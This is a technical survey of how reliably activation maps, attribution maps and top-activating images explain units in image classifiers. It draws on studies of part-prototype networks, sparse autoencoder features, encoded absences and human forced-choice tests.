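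*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared scale of this kind. For each concept, it calculates a reference value from the average activations of known examples, divides every map by that value, and caps the result at 1, so that people can compare maps across images and concepts. Because of the cap, two images above the reference value look the same, but readers could still tell them apart by their printed activations.

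### The bright place and the evidence

Even a well-drawn map shows only which cell was active. The pixels that made it active may be somewhere else.

The cell's receptive field is much larger than its 32-pixel square. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of this field but never uses it.

The pixels that most influence a cell usually lie in a smaller area within its receptive field, called the effective receptive field, and influence fades outwards roughly like a bell curve. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* therefore replaces bilinear interpolation with bell-shaped spots whose width matches that area. This blur is better justified than bilinear interpolation, but it still assumes that the influential pixels lie around the cell's position.

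Zhang and Günther tested that assumption on a photograph of a bear, using ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network with a 7 by 7 grid of cells. For each cell they examined, they changed the photograph's pixels in up to 500 small steps to push all the cell's activations towards zero. They took the pixels that changed most to be the ones that mattered to the cell. These pixels were on the bear's head or ear for some cells, but spread across its body and the background for others. In networks for face recognition, the cells of a shallower network depended on fairly fixed areas near their own positions, whereas in deeper networks the cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

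These are a few example images, and the procedure considers all the channels in a cell together, so a single unit might depend on a smaller area of the image. The procedure also finds pixels that could reduce the activations, which is slightly different from finding the pixels that produced them. Still, a bright spot in the top row of such a face network's activation map does not show that the evidence is on the forehead.

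The problem is worse in vision transformers. Their layers use self-attention, a step that updates each patch with information from all the others, weighted by their computed relevance. After several layers, the numbers at a patch's position may have little to do with what is visible there.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and their captions. They then compared where a feature was active with where an attribution method located the cause. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background. The attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. From the activation map alone, someone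 might have called it a floor feature. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose.

Han and colleagues then went through the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the attribution map. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and the early ones all involved the class token, an extra list of numbers that summarises the image and has no position in it. The share of mismatches peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22, often for abstract features such as "three" or "knight in armour". The researchers acknowledge that the sorting was subjective. Even in layer 22, about 86 per cent of the features they examined were active in roughly the right place, so an activation map is usually a reasonable first guess, but it does not show which features are the exceptions.

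### Attribution maps for the same unit

Several methods can produce an attribution map for a unit, and they differ in cost and in what exactly they measure.

RISE hides random parts of the image, runs the network again, and records how the output changes. Zhang and Günther used CorrRISE, a variant for comparing faces, with 500 random masks, each made of ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels. To explain a unit, one can record its activation $s_i$ under each mask $m_i$, and give pixel $p$ the value

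$$r(p) = \mathrm{corr}_i\big(m_i(p),\, s_i\big) ,$$

where $m_i(p)$ is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The value is high if the unit tends to be more active when the pixel is visible. The method needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings beyond the activation itself, but 500 masks for each of the nine gull images would mean running the network 4,500 times. The map also varies with the random masks, and large squares can't locate small details. Zhang and Günther raise a further objection: a black square has sharp edges, which may themselves be features that the network responds to. Blurring avoids the edges, but modern networks cope well with blurred images, so it may not remove the information.

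Relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues also use to rank images, needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. For ranking, it starts from a class score, and the map shows where the class prediction uses the unit. If it starts from the unit's own activation instead, the map shows what made the unit active. Achtibat and colleagues draw both kinds of map, and they look alike, so each needs a caption identifying which kind it is. The drawback is that different rules for distributing the relevance give different maps.

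Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid this choice by changing the network. Their models use B-cos layers, which have no constant offsets and scale each weighted sum by how well the input lines up with the weights:

$$f(x) = (\hat{w}\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat{w}, x)\rvert^{B-1} ,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1. For any particular image, a stack of such layers amounts to multiplying the pixels by one matrix, so the activation splits exactly into pixel contributions $c_p$:

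$$\sum_{x,y} a_{xy} = \sum_p c_p .$$

If the bird classifier were built this way, the contributions in the gull image would add up to 10. In the image of the other pale bird, they would add up to 98, because it has 49 cells that each contribute 2.

The contributions add up exactly, but they don't predict what would happen if someone edited the picture. The matrix depends on the image, so changing a pixel changes the matrix too, and removing a pixel with a contribution of 3 may not reduce the total by 3. The method also can't explain an ordinary network. It requires a B-cos network with a sparse autoencoder inserted, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 per cent compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. The features are then part of the network's computation. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted features in order of their calculated contribution, the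 class scores dropped faster than when the order came from older measures of importance. The evidence for the link from features to classes is therefore more direct than the evidence for the link from pixels to features, which rests mainly on the mathematics, along with ratings from participants who found many features easier to interpret with the maps.

ConEx works with existing networks but answers a different question. Elisha and colleagues start with a list of visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and use a segmentation model to find them in photographs. The concept's direction is the average activation of segments that contain it minus the average for segments of other concepts. They reduce this to one weight per channel and add up the channels' grids with these weights, which gives an ordinary activation map $M$ for that direction. They then multiply it, position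 by position, by the relevance $R$ that the same channels have for a class:

$$\text{concept importance} = M \cdot R .$$

The result is bright only where the concept is both active and important to the class. Since $M$ comes from the layer's grid, it has the same location problem as any other activation map. The method needs a segmentation model and relevance propagation. Elisha and colleagues offer maps only for convolutional networks because they regard localisation in transformers as unsolved.

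For a row of prototype images, the best complement to the activation map is a map that starts from the unit's own activation. Relevance propagation produces this map with the least computation, and masking is a useful check if the result looks strange. The maker can print the two maps side by side so that viewers can see whether they disagree, which would mean that the unit is using evidence from outside the area highlighted in the activation map.

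### Testing whether the marked place is the cause

The most direct test of an activation map is to remove what it marks and see whether the response disappears. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) applied this test to a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts and then chooses a class using only those predictions. The model was trained on bird photographs with labels showing whether each of 112 attributes was present, but not where it was.

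After the bill was edited out of a photograph, the model still predicted with high confidence that the bird had a black bill, a bill shorter than its head and an all-purpose bill shape. For two of these three concepts, its confidence stayed high even after the whole head was removed. The model must have been using other parts of the picture.

This example is a single photograph edited by hand, and it concerns outputs that were tied to labels during training, not a unit named afterwards. But Heidemann and colleagues also showed how such errors can arise. They generated training pictures of simple 3D shapes in which a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of triangles) always appeared together or not at all. On new pictures without this link, the model recognised the torus 99.5 per cent of the time, but its accuracy for the icosphere was only 43.1 per cent. It had apparently learned to report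 an icosphere whenever it detected a torus. With the full training set, the problem appeared only when the correlation between the shapes was about 0.9 or higher, but weaker correlations were enough when there was less training data.

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the maps of two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on a larger scale. ProtoTree arranges its comparisons in a decision tree. To draw a prototype, it keeps only the best-matching cell, sets all the others to zero and enlarges the grid. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that each kind of map marked as most important, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. They expressed the result on a scale where 200 means that the deletions had no effect. For ProtoTree's prototypes on bird photographs, the enlarged maps scored 196, so deleting the marked pixels hardly changed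 the similarity. Maps from relevance propagation did clearly better, scoring 153, but on average about three quarters of the similarity still remained after these small deletions.

They then counted the prototypes that seemed to show background, meaning those whose most important pixels overlapped with the bird's outline by less than 5 per cent. These made up 35.4 per cent of the prototypes with ProtoTree's own maps, but 0.5 per cent, a single prototype, with relevance propagation. In one example, the network appeared to compare only tree branches when it was also using the bird. A developer who trusted the original maps might have tried to fix a fault that the network didn't have.

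The error was much smaller for ProtoPNet, where the figure fell from 2.0 to 1.3 per cent with one underlying network. Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs around the bird, so even an inaccurate map was likely to highlight the bird. With another underlying network, 10 per cent of the prototypes remained on the background even with relevance propagation, so some of them may actually depend on the background.

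Sacha and colleagues drew ProtoPNet's usual box around the most similar part of each bird photograph, then searched for small changes to only the pixels outside the box that would lower the similarity score. The score fell by 23.7 per cent on average, so it depended partly on pixels outside the box. The network's accuracy dropped from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent.

The figure comes from a search for the most damaging changes, so it shows how much the surroundings can matter under attack. Ordinary variation in the background would probably have less effect, but a viewer would still be wrong to assume that the box contains all the evidence.

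### How much newer methods help

Defenders of these displays can reply that the problems come from particular networks and drawing methods, and that both are improving. Fairly good evidence supports this reply.

Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to keep the evidence inside the marked region. The network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the region blacked out, and the training penalises differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. With both measures, the drop in ProtoPNet's score under attack shrank from 23.7 to 1.7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Processing each image twice made training about 40 per cent longer. Covering random rectangles adds almost no training time, and on its own it reduced the drop to 5.0 per cent.

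The design of the network matters too. TesNet, a later part-prototype network that measures similarity differently, lost only 3.4 per cent without special training, and it was more accurate than ProtoPNet. The remedy worked less well for ProtoPool, a variant in which classes share prototypes. The drop shrank only from 11.2 to 8.4 per cent, and the marked box moved almost as much as before. Neither the remedy nor a different design helps with a finished network that nobody wants to retrain.

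For networks that are already trained, the alternative is better attribution. Han and colleagues tested it by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original in order of either activation or attribution. The feature's activation recovered considerably faster with attribution, and a version of relevance propagation adapted to self-attention gave the best results. Attribution gave a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place. The test is imperfect because a mostly blank image is unlike anything the network saw in training, but it treats both orders alike. Attribution requires a forward and a backward pass for each feature, which takes little computation for nine pictures but a lot when repeated for every feature in a large autoencoder.

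In a follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) make the attribution map a standard part of the label for any feature, in convolutional networks as well as transformers. They argue that neither the theoretical nor the average effective receptive field is enough, because viewers need to know which pixels mattered in the image in front of them. Someone making a display today can use the activation map to show where the unit was active, but a claim about what caused the activation needs an attribution map or a removal test.

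### A correct location leaves the concept open

Suppose every check succeeds and the bright spot in the gull image marks exactly the pixels that caused the activation, which are on the bird's wing. The unit could be responding to the wing's white color, its curved edge, its feathers, the fact that it belongs to a gull, or several of these together, and the map would look the same in each case.

Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that showing a part-prototype network relies on the bird does not show that it uses anything a person would recognise. Some of the matches they saw remained unintelligible even with better maps. They cite earlier work that changed one property of an image at a time, such as its hue, texture, shape or contrast, and recorded how the similarity to each prototype changed. Those edits apply to the whole image, so they can test a property's effect without a map of where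 that property appears.

One could turn the gull photograph yellow and run it through the network again. If the activation stays near 10, the unit probably doesn't depend on whiteness. If it falls sharply, colour matters, although the change may also have affected the water.

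## What the highest-activating images leave out

The yellow gull is useful because it separates a gull's shape from its whiteness, which always appear together in the row of nine prototype images. Those images also come from the very top of the unit's range and contain nothing that lowers its activation. And viewers have to assume that images that look alike to them are alike to the network.

### Several names fit the same row

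All nine images contain a gull, water, and a white shape on a blue background, and perhaps outstretched wings and a horizon. A unit that responds to any one of these properties, or only to two of them together, could have produced the row. The possible names for the unit imply different responses only to pictures that have some of these properties but not others.

| Picture | Unit responds to gulls | Unit responds to water | Unit responds to white shapes on blue |
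|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over water | active | active | active |
| Gull on a red roof | active | inactive | inactive |
| Empty lake | inactive | active | inactive |
| White sail on the sea | inactive | active | active |

Another nine photographs of gulls over water would be no help. For any two names $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{row})}{P(B \mid \text{row})} = \frac{P(\text{row} \mid A)}{P(\text{row} \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

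If the row of pictures is equally likely under both names, the first fraction on the right is 1, no matter how many pictures there are. Viewers then keep their initial preference, which for a bird classifier is probably "gull".

The full ranking of the collection contains more information than the row of nine images. If the collection has hundreds of pictures of open water and they all rank far below the gulls, the unit can't be responding to water alone. Someone who sees only the nine images doesn't know whether the collection contains such pictures. Even the full ranking can't show whether the unit responds to any gull or only to gulls over water, because the collection has no pictures of gulls away from water.

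La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) describe the same problem in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. A neuron's top images may not show whether it recognises planes or only planes in the sky. They suggest that labelled regions reduce the problem, since one can check whether the active area overlaps with the plane or the surrounding sky. This check helps when the activation map highlights the right place, which it doesn't always do, and it can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as a gull's shape and colour.

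A row of top-activating images can suggest two plausible names for a neuron, one of which holds up much better when tested. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the top images for neuron 162 of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They used an image generator to make new pictures from each phrase, and the neuron responded strongly to 26% of the beard pictures and 98% of the coat pictures. Pictures of curly coats presumably also contain dogs, so the test is stronger evidence against beards than for coats. A later section covers this and other checks.

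### The rest of the activation range

The nine gull images each have a highest activation of 10, for a total of 90. Suppose 2,000 other images in the collection show other pale birds, each with a highest activation of 2, for a total of 4,000. The gull images then account for 90 out of 4,090, or 2.2 per cent of the total for the two groups. Any activation elsewhere in the collection would lower that share.

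The row's share of the combined activation also falls if one counts every cell of the grid, because the gull image described earlier has one active cell and the pale-bird image has 49. If the other images in each group are similar, the share is about 0.05 per cent. This count matters for networks that average each grid before computing the class scores.

An activation of 2 could still be noise that makes no difference to the output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, therefore measured effects. They took ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, and set its channels to zero one at a time. For each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they recorded the change in accuracy and in loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The impact of channel $k$ on an image $x$ is

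$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2} ,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value with the channel minus the value without it, as a fraction of the network's total over all images. They then sorted the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top } \beta} \lvert I_k(x) \rvert}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lvert I_k(x) \rvert} .$$

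| Images with the highest activation | Share of all images | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

If every image mattered equally, the two percentages in each row would match. The top 15 images have almost nine times their proportional share of the effect, but more than 99.7 per cent of it comes from images that a display of the top 15 would leave out. The concentration is slightly greater in the last block of the network, where the top 15 images account for 0.319 per cent, and much weaker in the first layer, where they account for 0.054 per cent.

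The measure adds up the absolute changes in loss, so small changes on thousands of images can outweigh large changes on a few. Someone who cares only about a few extreme cases might reasonably give the top images more weight, but it would still be hard to argue that 15 images describe what the channel does for the network.

Showing only the top images does little harm when a neuron's lower activations come from weaker examples of the same concept, which is roughly the case for some neurons. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal bands and looked at which classes fell into each. Neuron 140 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds mostly to birds, with different types of birds in different bands. Neuron 136 is most active on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals, which a row of its top images would not show.

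Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as $w_1 \times \text{dog} + w_2 \times \text{pet}$, and testing the description by predicting activations on new images. A separate model estimates how likely each concept is to be present. For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the weighted sums' predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier naming method. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. Their method scored 0.07 on a scale where always using the neuron's mean activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Part of the shortfall may be due to the model that estimates the concepts, but a few words chosen to cover a neuron's whole activation range still leave out most of what these neurons contribute.

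La Rosa and colleagues used clustering to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the combination of three labelled concepts that best matched each range. In ResNet-18, they found that neuron 455 responds to streets in every range, with the settings becoming more specific as the activation rises. Neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They also found that lower activations often lie around the object that the highest ones mark. In the bird classifier, a unit like that might respond most strongly to the gull and more weakly to the water next to it.

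La Rosa and colleagues then went through 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85 per cent of them to be polysemantic across all five activation ranges. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) had found 31 per cent when looking only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues describe their judgement as subjective, and their criterion is also stricter, because one unrelated name among five is enough to make a neuron polysemantic.

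Some low activations probably have no nameable meaning. For 93 per cent of the neurons, the best match for the lowest range was a generic formula such as "black or blue or grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of formula. A generic formula was also the best match for the second-lowest range in 37 per cent of neurons, but in hardly any from the middle range upwards. The maker of a display can therefore ignore activations close to zero with some confidence, but should show a few images from the middle of the range. Ji and colleagues object that low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations, which is a good reason to put these images in a separate row with their activations printed underneath.

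In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a closely related fault in a language model. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten from each that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked convincing by itself. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, but also in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences.

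Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow part of language. They add that BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of activations, so the top ten sentences may resemble one another in ways that have little to do with what the neuron encodes. Differences in activation range also contribute. When they compared the top ten activations from two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, even the strongest sentence from one collection would have ranked below all ten from the other, so a person who searched both collections together would have seen one meaning and missed the other.

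### What lowers the activation

A unit can also depend on what a picture doesn't contain. Imagine another unit in the bird classifier, which takes the evidence for white plumage, $w$, and subtracts twice the evidence for a long neck, $n$:

$$z = w - 2n .$$

Such a unit would help tell gulls from swans. A gull with $w = 6$ and $n = 0$ gives 6, and a swan with $w = 6$ and $n = 5$ gives −4. The top images would all show white birds with short necks, and viewers would say the unit detects white plumage. They would have no reason to mention long necks, which are only one of countless things missing from the pictures. The activation map wouldn't help either. If the network sets negative values to zero, the swan gets the same activation as a short-necked brown bird, for which $w$ and $n$ are both 0.

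Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. In their definition, a neuron with activation $f$ encodes the absence of a concept in a picture $x$ if adding the concept would lower the activation:

$$f(x \text{ with the concept}) < f(x \text{ without it}) .$$

The concept has to suppress the neuron's activation. Its absence from the top images isn't enough, since most concepts never appear among the top images for most neurons. To be suppressed by the concept, the neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects it and a source of positive activation to suppress, such as a second concept or a constant offset. The definition assumes that one can add a concept without changing the rest of the picture. Adding something to a photograph always covers something else, so Hesse and colleagues can only approximate this.

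They first showed that ordinary training can produce such neurons. They generated 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 coloured pixels that were not green, and added one green pixel to half of the images. They then trained a two-layer network to detect the green pixel. Its "no green pixel" output learned a positive connection from a channel that reacts to red and blue and a negative connection from a channel that reacts to green.

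The patches that activated this output most contained no green pixels. An attribution map for an image without a green pixel highlighted the non-green pixels too. Anyone relying on either display would conclude that the output detects red and blue pixels, although the number of red and blue pixels is unrelated to the right answer. The green pixel appeared only when the researchers looked for the patches that activated the output least, or made its attribution map for an image from the other class. The tiny network did not always learn the task, and the researchers report the best of five training runs, so the experiment shows that a network can encode an absence but not how often this happens.

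A test on realistic networks started with the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer of several ImageNet classifiers. A 48-by-48-pixel patch was pasted into a random corner of each image, and the channel's activation was measured again. The patch was either random, one of those that activated the channel least, or, for comparison, one of those that activated it most.

| Network | Mean activation without a patch | With a random patch | With a least-activating patch | With a most-activating patch |
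|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, a random patch reduced the mean activation by about a tenth. A least-activating patch reduced it by more than two thirds in VGG19 and by more than four fifths in ResNet-50. The random patches also covered part of the picture and added sharp edges, so those effects can't explain the difference. But the activation is an average over the grid that includes negative values. Part of the drop could come from negative values in the patched corner, while the response to the preferred object elsewhere in the picture stays the same.

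The result for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is weaker. Hesse and colleagues found that the transformer's class token hardly reacted to the patches, so they used the lowest activation among all the tokens. Even with this measure, which is taken where suppression is strongest, the least-activating patch lowered activation by only 0.06 more than a random patch did. The numbers aren't directly comparable with those for the convolutional networks.

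All 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer had significantly different activations with the two kinds of patch. A significant difference can be small, so these counts don't show that absence is important to nearly every channel. The effect was much smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50 than in the last.

A neuron's label can contain "not" even if the neuron doesn't encode the absence of a concept. Mu and Andreas search for logical formulas that match a neuron's active regions, and some of these formulas exclude a concept. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the excluded concepts, the activation fell no further than with random patches. These concepts lie outside the neuron's active regions without suppressing the neuron.

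Absences seem to be most useful for telling similar classes apart. In a few selected examples, ResNet-50 channels that matter for one dog breed responded to that breed and were suppressed by features of a related one. Leonberger features, for instance, suppressed a channel that helps to identify Border collies. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the use of absences more directly with photographs of skin lesions, adding a colourful patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. After a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign", it recognised 88 per cent of ordinary malignant images, but only 17 per cent when they contained a patch. It was still using the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers discouraged that as well, the figure for images with a patch rose to 43 per cent.

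Adding a row of the least-activating images to the display takes almost no extra work, because the computer has already ranked the whole collection. The ranking has to use the values from before the network sets negative ones to zero. Otherwise thousands of images may tie at zero, and the ranking won't separate the ones that suppress the unit from the rest.

### When the network's similarity differs from ours

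Viewers name a row by looking for what its pictures have in common. This works only if the property that activated the unit is one that people can see. Part-prototype networks allow a direct comparison, because they give each pair of regions a similarity score. According to Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, ProtoPNet bases its score on the distance $d$ between the two regions' lists of activations:

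$$s = \log\!\left(\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}\right) ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, so the score is high when $d$ is close to zero. They argue that people can understand such a network only if two regions get a high score exactly when they look similar to a person. They found failures in both directions.

First they looked for regions that the network scores as similar but that look different to people. They changed the pixels of bird photographs by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice, with the changes chosen to raise the similarity score in the wrong place. In one example, the network had correctly matched a stored image of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the stored head to the bird's stomach with an even higher score, though it still identified the species correctly.

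They then tested the opposite case, using pictures that look the same to people. Before training, they compressed the images of 100 of the 200 bird species as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality. The networks gave high similarity scores to compressed test images of these species, but the scores dropped sharply for uncompressed versions of the same images. The display marked a part of the bird but did not show that compression had affected the score.

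The altered pixels come from a deliberate search, and neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such searches. The JPEG result is more worrying for someone making an ordinary display. The researchers arranged for compression to coincide with particular species, but something similar can happen by accident when pictures come from different sources. If all nine gull photographs came from one website, the unit might be responding to traces of that site's image compression, which no viewer would think to name as the concept. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

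In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show that a network can classify birds accurately even when its prototypes are regions of car photographs. They trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, to recognise bird species. They then replaced the stored bird regions with the car regions whose activations were closest to them, and retrained the last layer, which turns the similarity scores into a decision. The best of three versions classified 85.7 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent with bird prototypes. The smallest version fell further, from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent.

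The explanations for these decisions look absurd. For a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important evidence was that the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that networks of this kind are not inherently interpretable.

It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. Car prototypes would not arise by accident, because the standard procedure takes prototypes from the training images. But a classifier with a retrained last layer can recognise a species from its similarities to arbitrary reference pictures, as long as the pattern of similarities differs between species, just as one can locate a town from its distances to a few arbitrary landmarks.

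The matches also followed a pattern, with blue birds matched to blue parts of cars and black wings to black doors. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading much into such pairs, because people readily find a resemblance between two pictures shown side by side. The same caution applies to a row of nine top images. People can also alter a network deliberately so that a unit's top images mislead viewers.

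### The case for top images

Top images are still a sensible place to start because they are real photographs, so viewers know what they are looking at. The main alternative is to generate an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. But La Rosa and colleagues point out that generated images are often abstract, may show only a few of the patterns the unit responds to, and can differ from one run to the next.

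They also take little work to make. Running the 50,000 images through the bird classifier once gives the activations of all its units, so making the second row takes little more than sorting the images by activation. The maker doesn't need a list of concepts, labelled regions or a second network. The rows for the middle and bottom of the range come from the same computation.

The highest-activating images often correctly show what activates a neuron most strongly. Mu and Andreas found that 69 per cent of neurons were not polysemantic at the top of their activation range. They also found that vision neurons with interpretable concepts tend to be linked to better performance, which would be odd if the concept names were mostly accidents. Even Hoffmann and colleagues say that part-prototype networks usually make decisions that people can understand.

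Tests by Ji and colleagues give a rough idea of how often such names hold up. They took names from several earlier methods, most of which rely on highly activating images, and generated pictures from them to test on neurons in ResNet-50. The pictures activated the neurons strongly in 45 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the method, so a name taken from top images alone is a reasonable first guess but often fails this test. With names that had passed Ji and colleagues' own check, the rate was about 86 per cent. Their procedure also sets aside neurons that respond with similar strength to most images, so part of the improvement may come from keeping neurons that are easier to name.

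## Can people predict what a unit responds to?

If viewers have learned from a row of prototype images what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict its response to new pictures. Researchers began testing this in 2020. Most participants did better than chance, often by a wide margin. The margin is smaller on harder questions, and part of it doesn't come from the prototype images.

### One trial of the forced-choice test

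*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later experiments build on. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants choose the photograph they think strongly activates the unit by clicking a number from 1 to 3 that records how confident they are, then see the right answer. Guessing gives the right answer in 50 per cent of trials on average.

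Participants don't need to know what a unit is. Borowski and colleagues told lay people that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images". In an experiment, 10 experts and 13 lay people did about equally well.

Suppose a tester of the bird classifier shows viewers eight of the nine gull pictures and holds back the ninth. If the images that activate the unit least all show brown birds in undergrowth, viewers would then choose between the ninth gull and another brown bird. They would choose the gull whether they thought the unit responds to gulls, to water or to white shapes on blue. A correct answer shows that they noticed some difference between the strongest and weakest images, but it doesn't confirm any particular name for the unit.

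### Photographs or synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested synthetic images, a popular way of displaying units. A program makes each image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Extra rules keep the result from looking like noise and make the images in a set differ.

In theory, a synthetic image avoids the ambiguity of photographs because everything in it is there to raise the activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that the prototype images of a unit that responds to feathers would probably show whole birds.

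Ten people who knew convolutional networks took the test on 45 units of GoogLeNet, an older network of this kind. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs as examples, 82 per cent with synthetic images, and close to 50 per cent without examples. Their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs only as a simple baseline.

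A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and about 65 per cent if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for synthetic images. Showing more images helped, and so did including weakly activating ones, which is another reason to print the lowest-ranked images as well as the highest-ranked.

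One objection is that the new pictures were photographs, which favours examples that are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which is a good reply for someone choosing what to print. But the test did not measure whether synthetic images are better at separating properties that always occur together, such as gulls and water, which was supposed to be their strength.

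The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs. When the researchers stopped the synthesis early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The recognisable synthetic images therefore show how a unit behaves at activations far above those that photographs produce.

Zimmermann and colleagues later tested nine networks and found the same advantage for photographs in every network where they also tested synthetic images. They did not test synthetic images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Synthetic images from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input helped participants more than those from the ordinary version, but still much less than photographs did.

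### Harder questions

The two new photographs in the standard test come from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, so they are as easy as possible to tell apart. Borowski and colleagues chose them this way to find out how well people could do at best.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how covering part of a picture would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit, covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels at every possible position in turn, and kept the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw nine examples of what activates the unit, then chose the version they thought activated it more.

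This question can separate some names that tie on the standard test. If one square is over the gull and the other is over a patch of water, someone who believes the unit responds to gulls will answer differently from someone who believes it responds to water.

The researchers recruited 323 people online for the project and compared five kinds of examples, with 50 participants for each.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
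|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–68% |

Even without examples, people score above 50 per cent, probably because they expect a unit to respond to the main object. Always choosing the picture in which the main object is less covered would have scored 63 per cent, as would always choosing the picture in which the square hides the plainer area. People shown nine examples scored only 3 to 5 points higher than these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

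The mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images was no better than either kind alone. The partly blurred photographs, which were sharp only in the patch that most affected the unit's activation, much like a prototype image with a mask, didn't help either. There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The covered patch has a fixed size, which may not fit what the unit responds to, and in some trials the two versions had similar activations, so there was little difference to predict. Scores tended to be higher where the difference was larger.

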